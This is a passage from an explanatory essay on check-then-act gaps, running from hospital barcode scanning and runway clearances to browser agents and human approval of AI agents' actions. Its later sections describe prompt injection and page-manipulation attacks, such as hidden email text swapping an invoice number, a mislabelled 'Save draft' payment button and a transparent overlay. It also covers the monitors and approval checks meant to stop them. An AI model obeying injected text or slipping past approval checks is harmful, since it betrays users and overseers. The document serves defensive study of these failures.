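| The doctor has cancelled the order | a warning that Helen has no order for this drug |
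| The doctor has cut the dose to 5 milligrams | a warning that the strength is wrong |
| Daniel is at another patient's bed | a warning, unless that patient has the same order |
| Another nurse has already given and recorded the dose | a warning that no dose is due |
| Helen's blood pressure has fallen, but the order is the same | no warning |

The scan catches a change only if the doctor has entered it. If she only tells a colleague, Daniel's scanner will accept the old dose. She could also cancel the order after the scan but before Helen swallows the tablet. Daniel can keep the time between scan and swallowing to a few seconds by scanning at the bedside.

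*Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon et al., 2010) studied a bar-code system at a large teaching hospital. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the system. Errors other than giving a drug early or late occurred in 11.5% of doses without it and 6.8% with it. Such errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6% of doses.

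This study also lacked random assignment, but it measured the errors that scanning is designed to prevent, whereas the checklist studies measured deaths and complications, which have many other causes. The hospital introduced scanning together with an electronic record of each patient's medication. On units without the system, staff copied orders by hand, and 6.1% of the copies contained a mistake. The electronic record eliminated these mistakes because staff no longer had to copy orders. Some of the improvement at the bedside may therefore have come from giving nurses the current order rather than from the scanning itself.

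### Wristbands on door frames

Scanning a patient barcode protects Helen only if the barcode is attached to her. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied five hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff and examining the software's logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts, door frames or their own belt rings, and others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them round together.

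If Daniel scans a label on the door frame, the software identifies the patient who is supposed to be in that room. If the ward moved Helen during the night and put someone else in her bed, the scan will still match Helen's order, and he will give her tablet to the other patient. If he scans the drugs for a whole corridor at half past eleven, every check may pass and then go out of date before he reaches the last bed. In both cases, the log looks the same as it would after a proper scan.

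The researchers traced the workarounds to 31 kinds of cause, most of them practical. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, drug labels were torn or missing, batteries ran out, and wireless connections failed. Nurses also overrode the software's warnings for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of drugs. Some overrides were probably right, since an unreadable label doesn't mean the drug is wrong. But if false warnings are common, a nurse may start to dismiss the real ones, as with the permission prompts in the previous section. Spare wristbands, working scanners and a barcode on every packet would reduce the need for workarounds more than telling nurses again not to use them.

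### Does a second nurse help?

For some drugs, hospitals require a second nurse to check the dose. In principle, if Daniel misses one error in ten and a colleague independently misses one in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if Daniel says, "This is Helen's 10 milligrams, can you confirm?", which researchers call a primed check, his colleague may look for agreement and make the same mistake.

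Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%) and a primed check for about 92%. Among these 3,563 doses, the error rate was not significantly lower for those that received a second check than for those that did not.

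The study is therefore good evidence against primed checks, but 36 cases are too few to judge independent ones. Nurses also asked for a second check on 416 doses that didn't require one, and errors were less common among these than among similar doses that didn't get a second check. Perhaps they asked when they had a real doubt and their colleague took the question seriously, or perhaps the nurses who asked were more careful in general.

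Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A hospital could use that time for fewer, properly independent checks of the most dangerous drugs. The second nurse would read the order and work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer.

Two nurses who check a dose independently can still make the same mistake if they use the same outdated source. If both read the list printed at eight, they would conclude that Helen should get 10 milligrams, and their agreement would make the mistake look safer. A single nurse who opened the current order would find the 5-milligram dose. Someone still has to measure Helen's blood pressure again before giving her the tablet, to find out whether even 5 milligrams is now too much.

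## Runway clearances and changing traffic

Pilots need a controller's permission, called a clearance, to land, take off or cross a runway at an airport with a control tower. In the United States, a controller may clear an aircraft to land while another is still using the runway, if she expects the other to leave in time. Controllers in many other countries usually wait until the runway is free. The American practice gives pilots an early answer, but the controller is relying on a forecast that the runway will be empty, whereas the stock record Ana read was correct at the time.

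Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, describes a clearance as "predicated on known traffic and known physical airport conditions". Pilots remain responsible for the safety of their own aircraft. If a landing looks unsafe, they can abandon it and climb away in a go-around.

### What a readback confirms

After a controller gives a clearance, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes, such as a wrong runway number or an instruction accepted by the wrong crew. This readback can confirm that the message arrived intact, but not that the runway is still free. Similarly, a fingerprint confirms that a Terraform plan is the one a reviewer approved.

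Studies of American tower recordings published in 1993 and 1996 found mistakes in at most 1% of readbacks. Controllers failed to correct 40% of those mistakes, so up to 4 clearances in 1,000 went ahead with an uncorrected error. A later study of approach control, which guides aircraft towards the airport, found mistakes in 6% of readbacks and reported that controllers missed 92% of them, or about 55 per 1,000 readbacks. Much of the difference between these results may come from how the researchers counted errors.

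### Ninety seconds at Austin

On 4 February 2023, a FedEx cargo plane that was about to land flew over a Southwest Airlines plane taking off from the same runway. At their closest, the two were 150 to 170 feet apart, less than the length of the FedEx plane. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the event in its final report, *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024).

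The airport at Austin, Texas, was in freezing fog, with visibility of about a quarter of a mile. The controller could not see the Southwest plane, and the tower had no equipment for tracking aircraft on the ground. He had cleared the FedEx plane to land about six minutes before it reached the runway.

| Time | Event | FedEx's distance from the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 6:38:47 | Southwest reports that it is "short of" the runway and ready | 4.4 miles |
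| 6:38:58 | the controller clears Southwest for takeoff | 3.9 miles |
| 6:39:29 | FedEx asks whether it is still cleared to land | 2.6 miles |
| 6:39:44 | Southwest is entering the runway | 2 miles |
| 6:39:55 | Southwest stops on the runway to test its engines | about 1.5 miles |
| 6:40:10 | the controller asks whether Southwest is moving, and its captain answers "rollin' now" | 0.8 miles |
| 6:40:14 | Southwest starts to accelerate | under 0.7 miles |
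| 6:40:29 | FedEx begins its go-around | just past the start of the runway |

The Southwest plane was about 550 feet short of the line beside the runway, but the controller assumed it was already waiting there and didn't ask for its position. He considered Southwest the airline most reliably ready to go, and expected the plane to be gone before FedEx arrived.

The morning's earlier departures suggest this forecast was wrong from the start. FAA rules require an arriving plane to be at least two miles from the runway when a departing one begins its takeoff roll. The FedEx plane passed that point 46 seconds after the controller cleared Southwest for takeoff. In the nine earlier departures with usable data, the time from clearance to takeoff roll ranged from 49 seconds to 1 minute 51 seconds, so even the quickest would have begun its roll three seconds too late.

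The Southwest crew stopped on the runway for 19 seconds to test the engines for ice. They didn't tell the controller they would need this time, which the NTSB lists as a contributing factor. But their total time of 1 minute 20 seconds was only two seconds above the morning's average. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the controller's assumption that Southwest would leave before FedEx arrived.

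The FedEx crew heard the takeoff clearance and were worried enough to check their own clearance to land. The controller confirmed it and told them that the other plane would depart first. He based his answer on the same mistaken understanding as the original clearance, so asking him again gave the crew no new information about the runway.

First officer Robert Bradeen said in an interview for *Austin Encounter Highlights Two Pilots Flight Deck* (2023), published by the pilots' union ALPA, that the captain was flying an approach set up for an automatic landing because of the fog. Bradeen's job was to watch the instruments, but he looked outside because he was concerned about the other plane. At about 150 feet, he saw a light and then the other plane's outline, and he called for a go-around. The captain, who could see only fog, began the go-around, but their FedEx plane sank to 31 feet before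 it started to rise.

The controller realised that something was wrong when FedEx was two miles out and he still couldn't hear Southwest's engines. He hesitated to send FedEx around because Southwest might have been lifting off, which would have put both planes in the air close together. The NTSB concluded that he could have held Southwest until FedEx had landed, or cancelled the takeoff and sent FedEx around. He said he was under no pressure to hurry the departure.

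### Runway status lights

Runway status lights provide a check that doesn't depend on the controller's understanding of what is happening on the runway. Kuffner (2005) describes the system, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed for the FAA. Radar and other sensors track aircraft on and near the ground, and software turns on red lights in the pavement when a runway is unsafe to enter or take off from.

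A crew should stop at a red light and call the tower even if it has a valid clearance. When the lights are off, the crew still needs a clearance to move (AVweb, *Runway Stop Lights Prove Useful At DFW*).

Dallas/Fort Worth airport began testing runway status lights on one runway in 2005. According to AIN's *DOT IG runway status lights reduce incursions* (2008), the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that runway incursions there fell by 70%. An incursion happens if an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The runway had 10 incursions in the 29 months before testing began, so a 70% fall means 3 in the following 29 months. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only 13 incursions on one runway.

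ADB SAFEGATE, a company that helped install the lights, cites a 2017 report of a 52% fall in the average incursion rate at 15 airports. The company has an interest in the result, and the airports may have made other safety improvements over the same period.

The lights also have to avoid false warnings. They react to every plane that uses the runway, so they can activate 3,000 times a day, according to AviationPros' *D/FW Tests Could Prevent Deadly Runway Accidents*. If one in a thousand activations were wrong, crews on a busy runway would see three false signals a day and might start to doubt the real ones. The inspector general's staff found no such problem at Dallas, where the users they met agreed that the lights worked as intended and didn't slow traffic.

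Austin could not have used the lights in 2023, because they depend on the ground surveillance that its tower lacked. By July 2021, only 20 American airports had them.

### A fire truck at LaGuardia

LaGuardia Airport in New York did have the lights when a passenger jet hit a fire truck there on 22 March 2026, killing both pilots. The following account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, which may change and doesn't determine a cause.

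According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, the controller cleared the jet to land at 11:35:07 pm. At 11:37:04, with the jet about a quarter of a mile from the runway, he cleared a convoy of emergency vehicles to cross the same runway. The lead truck's crew read the clearance back and started to move, and the jet struck the truck about 20 seconds later.

The truck's clearance was wrong when the controller gave it. The jet's landing clearance depended on an empty runway, so it went out of date when the controller cleared the truck to cross. The readback confirmed only that the firefighters had heard the instruction to cross.

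The controller tried to withdraw the truck's clearance at 11:37:12 and again at 11:37:20. CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message* reports that a firefighter in the truck heard the call to stop but didn't at first know which vehicle it was for. The tower's collision alarm didn't sound because the seven vehicles had no transponders (radio devices that identify them) and the system could not track them reliably.

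The red lights were on when the truck set off and went out as it reached the edge of the runway, about three seconds before the collision. According to WTOP News' *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026), the lights are designed to turn off two or three seconds before a plane reaches the intersection. This is presumably meant to let waiting traffic move as soon as the plane has passed. The timing is also based on a forecast that nobody can get onto the runway in those last seconds before the plane has gone by, but a truck that is already moving can.

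John Cox, a former airline pilot, told WTOP News that the truck should never have entered the runway while the lights were red, whatever the controller said. Jeff Guzzetti, another safety expert, said the lights may have been hard to see on wet pavement in the dark.

The preliminary report found that two controllers were on duty, as scheduled, and that one was handling both landing aircraft and ground vehicles while the other dealt with an emergency. A government source later told CBS News that two other controllers had left early that night (*LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*, 2026). The final report should address whether this contributed to the collision.

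### Clearance void times

Some departure clearances expire. Suppose a pilot at an American airfield without a control tower phones at 2:05 for permission to fly through cloud. The controller clears her route but adds that the clearance is void if she hasn't taken off by 2:20. Controllers can then plan other flights without keeping the airspace open for her all afternoon.

If the pilot is still on the ground at 2:20, she can't use the clearance and must tell the controller that she hasn't left. The controller can't give the airspace to someone else at 2:20, because she may have taken off at 2:19 and be climbing unseen through cloud. Other instrument flights at that airfield normally have to wait until she makes contact or 30 minutes have passed. If she hasn't made contact by then, the controller treats her as overdue and starts a search.

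Controllers have to wait out the extra half hour because they can't reject a plane that is already in the air, the way a storage server can reject a late write from a program whose lease has expired.

To be useful at Austin, a similar limit would have had to apply to entering the runway, with enough time left for Southwest to depart. A limit that only required Southwest to begin its takeoff by 6:39:44 or not at all would have expired too late, because by then the plane was already on the runway and in FedEx's way.

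### When a warning contradicts the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on converging paths at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested. Each plane carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two planes are close to colliding, their systems coordinate instructions, called resolution advisories, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

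According to the German accident investigators' final report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Its TCAS then advised the crew to climb, but they kept descending as the controller had instructed. The 757's crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory. The planes collided 36 seconds after that advisory, killing all 71 people on board.

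The 757's crew did not tell Zurich they were descending until 13 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's crew never reported their advisory. So for most of the 36 seconds, the controller had no way of knowing that his instruction contradicted the equipment.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the 757 had stayed level. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS, so the crews needed an advance rule about which took precedence. The BFU found the rules of the time incomplete and partly contradictory.

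According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, responded that an advisory takes precedence over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made explicit that pilots must follow an advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

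A critic writing in FlightGlobal called mandatory compliance misguided because the system's calculations can fail when several aircraft are in conflict. He argued that a controller's slip of the tongue had led the Tupolev's crew to believe there was a third plane. But a crew with half a minute to act can hardly work out whether the calculation is wrong, and if each crew may choose whether to comply, neither can rely on the other. The exception for avoiding the ground is easier to justify, since pilots may know about a mountain that the signals exchanged between aircraft don't reveal.

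The rule for runway lights can be simpler because a truck or a taxiing plane can usually stop safely. It waits if either the controller or the lights signal it not to move, and a false warning causes a short delay. Two planes in flight can't stop and wait for the controller to resolve a disagreement, so their crews need one instruction that both will follow.

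## AI agents on web pages that change

A browser agent is a program that uses a language model to operate web pages for a person. The program captures the current page, the model chooses an action, such as clicking "Buy", and the program carries out the action and captures the page again. The model usually takes 5 to 15 seconds to choose. The page keeps running during that time, so the click may land on something that wasn't there when the program captured the page.

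To study this, Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a set of nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added five tasks on real sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. In each case, the planned action comes to refer to a different target or value, or is no longer valid. They tried ten open-source agents on three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example | Seven agents that click coordinates | Three agents that choose elements |
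|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (5 cases) | a subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | failed all 5 | passed all 5 |
| Data (7 cases) | a ticket rises from 500 to 700 dollars | failed all 7 | failed all 7 |
| Expiring state (2 cases) | a one-time login code runs out | failed both | failed both |

The test pages change while the model is choosing, so these results show that the agents had no working check, but they don't measure how often ordinary browsing goes wrong. They also count minor and serious failures alike, such as reporting Apple's share price a few seconds late and buying the 700-dollar ticket. Many real shops show the total again before payment, which gives the agent another chance to notice a changed price, but in the ticket test the page after the "Buy" button doesn't show the new price.

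### Coordinates and elements

Some agents work from a screenshot and click a point on it, such as 400 pixels across and 300 down. If a pop-up then puts a "Subscribe" button at that point, the agent clicks "Subscribe". Other agents read the page's structure and tell the browser to click a particular element, such as the link to the article. The browser still clicks the link if it has moved, but the click usually fails if the link is gone.

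How the agent clicks matters, not how it reads the page. Midscene, one of the ten agents, reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

An element reference works like the file descriptor in the Unix race, which determines which file a program uses but not what the file contains. Suppose Tara tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The model sees a price of $500 and chooses the "Buy" button. The price rises to $700 before the click arrives, but the button is still the same element in the same place. Both kinds of agent click the correct button and exceed her limit.

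### Watching the page while the model plans

Jiang and colleagues' remedy checks the page again just before each action:

1. When the agent captures the page, the software attaches two observers that browsers already provide. One records added or removed elements, new text, and changes to attributes such as a link's address. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The observers keep recording while the model chooses an action.
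3. Just before the action, the software reads the records.
4. If there are none, the agent acts. If there are any, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

In Tara's case, the change from 500 to 700 produces a record, so the agent doesn't buy. A fall from 500 to 490 would stop the purchase too, because the software checks for any change and doesn't compare the new price with her limit.

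The researchers added this check to one of the ten agents, an OpenAI sample program, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The fault occurred in every case without the check and never occurred with it. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference, because the model still had only the old page to work from.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because the page changed in every case, so software that refused every action would also have prevented every fault. Stopping doesn't complete the task either. For example, an agent that stops when its login code expires still hasn't logged in.

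The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each round of the loop. False alarms are likely to cause longer delays. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can trigger the check, but they didn't measure how often. If a page refreshes an advertisement once every 30 seconds on average, at random times, and the agent needs twenty actions with ten seconds of planning each, its chance of finishing without a stop is exp(−rw), or about 1 in 800. A usable version would have to ignore changes that don't matter to the action, so someone would have to decide in advance which changes matter.

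### The last tenth of a second

The check leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, because the automation software sends the two to the browser as separate commands. The browser also reports changes with a slight delay, so the page may already have changed when the software finds no change.

If relevant changes arrive once a minute on average, the chance of one is about 15% during ten seconds of planning and 0.2% during the 0.13 seconds after the check. An attacker who controls the page can choose when to change it but has to guess when the model will finish planning. If planning ends at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds, a change at 13 seconds succeeds only if the check took place in the preceding 0.13 seconds, which has a 2.6% chance (0.13/5).

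The attack succeeded twice in 1,000 real attempts with the change at 13 seconds, and three times in another 1,000 with the change at a random time. The researchers note that real planning times don't stay within a fixed range and that the gap also varies, which may explain why the attack succeeded less often than the simple model predicts. On a website that thousands of agents visit, it could still succeed against a few of them.

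Jiang and colleagues suggest two additions to browsers. One would briefly freeze part of a page while the agent acts. The other would let the agent attach a condition to an action, such as "click this button if its label and position are still the same". The browser would check the condition and click in one atomic step.

### Fused tool calls

Agents also send requests, known as tool calls, directly to other programs. Suppose an agent checks that a chat channel contains only employees and then posts a salary list there. If somebody adds an outsider between the check and the post, the outsider can read the list.

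In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, chat, travel and office work. They labelled a task as exposed if its correct sequence of calls reads something and later relies on it being unchanged. This label, which means that a fault could occur but not that one did, applied to 56 of the 66 tasks.

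They tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. The tasks were so explicit that the model had little choice about which tools to use.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of calls, using a list that GPT-4o had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It found 25% of the exposed cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans, where it was only slightly better than chance at telling exposed plans from safe ones.
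- Fusing a risky pair into a single tool cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the chat tasks, because the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting the second call.

All three together reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, the number of vulnerable runs fell from about eight to five, which could easily be chance. A large effect would have been surprising, since rewriting changed few plans and the monitor missed most of the pairs that needed fusing.

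The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 exposed plans, which are 83% of the 66 plans. The 12% may include only the runs the monitor flagged. A monitor that finds 14% of the 55 exposed plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66.

Fusing works best when a fixed rule, such as "post only if every member is an employee", can replace the model's decision. It doesn't suit a task where the model must read an email before deciding what to do. Even with a suitable rule, the fused tool may make two requests to the chat service, and somebody could join the channel between them.

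### Tests with 2026 models

Newer models still take seconds to choose an action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) tested agents that operate a whole desktop and measured an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click with Claude Opus 4.6 over ten tasks.

Xu's remedy takes a second screenshot just before the click, then compares the screenshot and the list of open windows with the earlier ones. With Claude, it stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen. In another 45 trials, a transparent layer covered the page and sent the order form to the attacker. The two screenshots looked the same, and the check stopped only one of these attacks, by coincidence. Xu's attacker could already run programs on the victim's computer, so these conditions were harder than those on an ordinary changing page.

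The check took less than 0.1 seconds and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but it may do worse on a busy shopping site. It stops the agent if more than 0.2% of the screen changes outside a small square around the click. On the screen Xu used, that is about 64 by 64 pixels, so a rotating advertisement would probably trigger the check.

After a stop, an agent can look at the page again and make a new choice, but this takes several more seconds. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured the effect with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They compared keeping the original action, restarting the model on a newer screenshot, and having simple software update the click's position or the typed code. The table gives successes in 100 trials:

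| What changes on the screen | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting works if the page changes once and then settles. If the balloon keeps drifting, the delay from restarting can make an otherwise successful click miss. Updating avoids this problem because it typically takes about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang had to write the update software for each task.

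Updating an action can't fix a choice that has become wrong. In another of their tasks, a trading signal changes from "buy" to "sell" while the model is working, so the agent has to decide again rather than just update where it clicks. Similarly, software that simply updated the price in Tara's order would buy the ticket for 700 dollars.

### Chrome's own check

Chrome has a built-in agent, and the code of Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, includes a check for this fault. The check saves the page content the agent last observed and compares the action's target with it just before the agent acts. If they don't match, it logs "TOCTOU Check Failed" and drops the action.

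According to a comment in a copy of the code on GitCode, the check is synchronous, so the browser's live state can't change between the check and the start of the action. An outside program that sends the check and the action as two separate commands can't guarantee this. But the check applies to the target, so a "Buy" button would probably pass if it stayed the same while the price beside it changed.

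Comparing the live page with the last observation also avoids a weakness in *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on several kinds of device. *Nexus* ties each browser action to a numbered snapshot of the page. In tests, it rejected both actions that relied on an old snapshot when it had since taken a newer one, but it allowed both when the page had changed without a new snapshot. Terraform's serial likewise misses edits made in the cloud console.

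Outdated page data can also stop Chrome's agent from finishing a task. Chrome Story's *Chromium Merges Fix for Form-Filling Failures in Chrome’s Gemini Agent* (2026) describes a bug in which the agent tried to fill in forms using an old record of their fields, some of which were no longer visible. The fix makes the agent click the first field before filling it in.

No published test appears to measure how well commercial browser agents handle pages that change while the model is choosing an action. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* covers seven products, including Chrome with Gemini, but examines whether agents weaken the barriers that keep one website from reading another's content.

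### A maximum price at the seller

Buyers usually give an agent a spending limit in words. When Google launched Chrome's agent in January 2026, one sample request was to fill a shopping cart without spending more than 75 dollars (9to5Google, 2026). The model can apply such a limit only to the prices it has seen.

A check in the browser can catch some changes but not all, because the price on Tara's screen is only a copy, like a supplier's price stored in a buyer's database. If the seller raises the price before the page refreshes, the observers detect no change, and the agent buys. Freezing the page during the click would only preserve the old copy.

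The agent can prevent this problem by sending the limit with the order, as in "buy this ticket if it costs at most 600 dollars", provided the seller's server enforces it. The server can check the limit and complete the sale in one atomic step, as with the minimum in Elena's blockchain trade. The sale would go through at 505 dollars and fail at 700, and a new advertisement would not affect it.

Most shops' checkout pages have no field for a maximum price. Google's *The new era of browsing* announces that Chrome will support the company's Universal Commerce Protocol, and a protocol of this kind could carry a price limit if sellers agreed to enforce it. Tara would still have to trust the seller, which could ignore her limit or raise the price to 599 dollars, just under it. A spending cap at her bank would block a charge of 700 dollars but wouldn't stop the seller from charging 599.

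Servers already enforce other conditions this way, such as the time limit on a login code. But if the model always takes longer than the code lasts, the agent can keep requesting new codes and never log in.

A check in the browser is still useful for mistakes that the seller can't detect. If a row of tickets shifts and the agent clicks Sunday's instead of Saturday's, the server receives a valid order for Sunday at a price within Tara's limit.

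## Tying an AI agent's action to what a person approved

Nadia manages a company's accounts. An AI agent asks her to approve changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid" in the company's database, and she agrees. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, a preprint, use this invoice to show three ways in which an approval and its result can come apart:

- The company blocklists the vendor after Nadia approves, and the agent makes the change anyway.
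- The database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes. The trigger also writes a notification, which Nadia never approved.
- The agent sends a payment request to an outside service and gets no reply. If it sends the request again, the company may pay twice.

A system can bind Nadia's approval to the exact call the agent makes to a tool, to a list of changes that may result, or to a goal with limits, such as "settle this invoice, but pay nothing to a blocklisted company". Each choice handles the three problems differently:

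| Approval bound to | Vendor blocklisted | Trigger writes a notification | No reply to the payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact call | goes ahead | goes ahead | a repeat goes ahead unless the approval is single-use |
| a list of permitted changes | goes ahead | stops | no comparison until the result is known |
| a goal with limits | stops, if whoever judges it knows about the blocklist | depends on the judge | no judgment until the result is known |

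### The exact call

To bind an approval to a call, the system writes the tool's name and arguments in a standard form and computes a hash, the kind of fingerprint that can also identify a saved Terraform plan. For the invoice, the call might be:

```
update_invoice(id=4711, status="paid")
```

Just before the call runs, the system computes the hash again and refuses the call if it differs. The standard form prevents a refusal when the agent has only reordered the arguments. The preprint *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the permissions for the protected arguments, the effect and the use itself must all refer to the same standard-form action.

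This binding works best against substitution. If hidden text in an email leads the agent to replace 4711 with 4712, the hash changes and the call fails. In the preprint *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) tested exact matching against an attacker who controlled everything the agent proposed. Their system blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests.

Exact matching also blocked a lot of useful work. Under the strictest rules, ordinary agents completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks with one model, down from 41, and 25 with another, down from 42. In 33 of the 38 cases that failed only under these rules, the agent had called an approved function with different arguments. The approved calls came from the benchmark's reference answers, so some of the refused calls may have been reasonable alternatives.

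Without protection, the same two models carried out the attacker's goal in 1 and 7 of 144 attempts. A company facing such attacks would lose many completed tasks to prevent a few harmful actions. In a later run with a looser approval that allowed three uses, one model completed 22 tasks instead of 12 and the other completed 26 instead of 17, and no attacks succeeded. Tong and colleagues caution that these runs don't establish how much of the gain came from the looser rules.

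The hash doesn't help when the call stays the same but its result changes. For example, blocklisting the vendor or adding a trigger to the database doesn't alter the call. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026), another preprint, cites security companies' reports of a similar problem in coding agents. The approval prompt showed a path inside the user's project, but a link at that path redirected the write to a different file, as in the Unix file race.

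### What the approver reads

A hash protects the stored call, but Nadia approved the description of it on her screen. Weng's preprint *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026) points out that coding agents write their own descriptions of the action in the approval prompt. If hidden text has misled the agent, the description can be wrong even though the hash matches.

In Weng's remedy, consent integrity, separate software decodes the real command, builds the prompt from it, and binds the approval to what runs. According to *Approval Laundering* (2026), also a preprint, this software shows every security-relevant fact it can reliably extract. If it can't classify an action, it marks the action as high-risk or impossible to inspect. The paper also classifies the ways one action can replace another between approval and execution.

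In the preprint *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) note that Weng assumes a secure display instead of building one, doesn't test live agents, and reports a high rate of unnecessary prompts. They apply the same idea to browser agents. Suppose Nadia's agent uses a web page where a button labelled "Save draft" transfers $5,000 to a thief. A prompt that repeats the label would ask her to approve saving a draft. Their card instead shows the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit. It appears in a part of the browser that the page can't alter, and "Deny" is the default.

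The card also adds a check after approval: when the request leaves the browser, the software compares its recipient and amount with the ones Nadia approved. If the page has swapped the account number since she clicked, the software cancels the payment and shows the card again. A new advertisement doesn't trigger this check, as it would in software that watches the page for any change. The check doesn't compare invoice numbers, though, so a page could probably still apply the payment to another invoice from the same vendor for the same amount.

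In tests with 24 scenarios, 78% of attacks succeeded without a prompt, 72% with a prompt based on the page's label, and none with the card. The share of legitimate tasks completed was about the same in each case. However, a program, rather than a person, played the approver, and it refused every action the card marked as high-risk. The results show that the card supplied the right information, but a person who clicks through prompts could still approve the transfer.

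### A list of permitted changes

An approval can also state what may be different afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call the approved changes A and the actual changes E. Both are lists that count repeated items. For the invoice with the trigger:

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification for 4711}

If the system has established every relevant change, the result is exact when E = A and diverged when E ≠ A, as in this case. If the system can't establish whether it has found every relevant change, the result is indeterminate.

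This binding works best against hidden effects, which even a careful approver can't find in the call. The researchers made 38 pairs of actions that looked identical before execution, but one action in each pair was harmless and the other had a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, approved 8 pairs and held back 30, so it let through 8 hidden effects and stopped 30 harmless actions. Any approver with the same information would face this trade-off. Comparing the results after execution told the two actions apart in all 38 pairs.

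The list doesn't catch the blocklisting, because the agent still makes only the approved change. The list also has to be detailed enough to tell different changes apart. In its simplest form, it records only the type of change, the table and the number of writes, so changing invoice 4711 to "cancelled" would look the same as changing it to "paid". A more detailed list records the individual invoice and its new value.

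Somebody has to work out those details before the action runs. In one of the researchers' test tasks, a customer has received a phone but wants to cancel a phone case that hasn't shipped. The list has to state that the case becomes cancelled, the order becomes partially cancelled, and nothing else changes. It also has to state that the refund for the case is 35 and how the shop pays it. A refund of 36 then counts as a mismatch. People are unlikely to write such lists by hand, so a company's software would have to calculate them from the company's business rules and show them to the approver.

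Even if the list for each action is correct, the lists can miss the actions' combined effect. Suppose Nadia has forbidden payments totaling more than 10,000 dollars a month to this vendor, and the agent has three invoices for 4,000 dollars each. Each payment may match its own list, but the third would exceed her limit. The preprint *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a record that shows the approver what the pending action would complete when combined with earlier ones.

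*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a preprint about coding agents, describes software that runs a command before asking for approval, instead of predicting what it will do. The software saves a snapshot of an isolated computing environment, runs the command there once, and records its effects. The approver then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. If Nadia's database ran in such an environment, she could see the notification before deciding, and approving would keep the result she had seen. This works because the environment has no network connection, so it can't preview a payment through a bank.

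### EffectMatch step by step

Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, combines a list of permitted changes with a check that the approval is still current. For invoice 4711, it works as follows:

1. The company's software states the permitted changes, and Nadia approves them. EffectMatch ties her approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and one execution. If the blocklisting has changed the task's state, the approval no longer applies.
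2. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the command runs. If the program then crashes, the approval stays used, so restarting can't make the change twice.
3. It checks that every route by which the command could leave a lasting change is either observed or blocked. If it finds a route it can't classify, it stops.
4. It runs the command in a database transaction and holds the transaction open. The trigger also runs, and an audit record lists both the invoice update and the notification. The database can still undo both.
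5. It compares the actual changes with the approved ones. If they match, it checks the conditions again and commits that same transaction. If they differ, it rolls back both writes, and the invoice stays pending.
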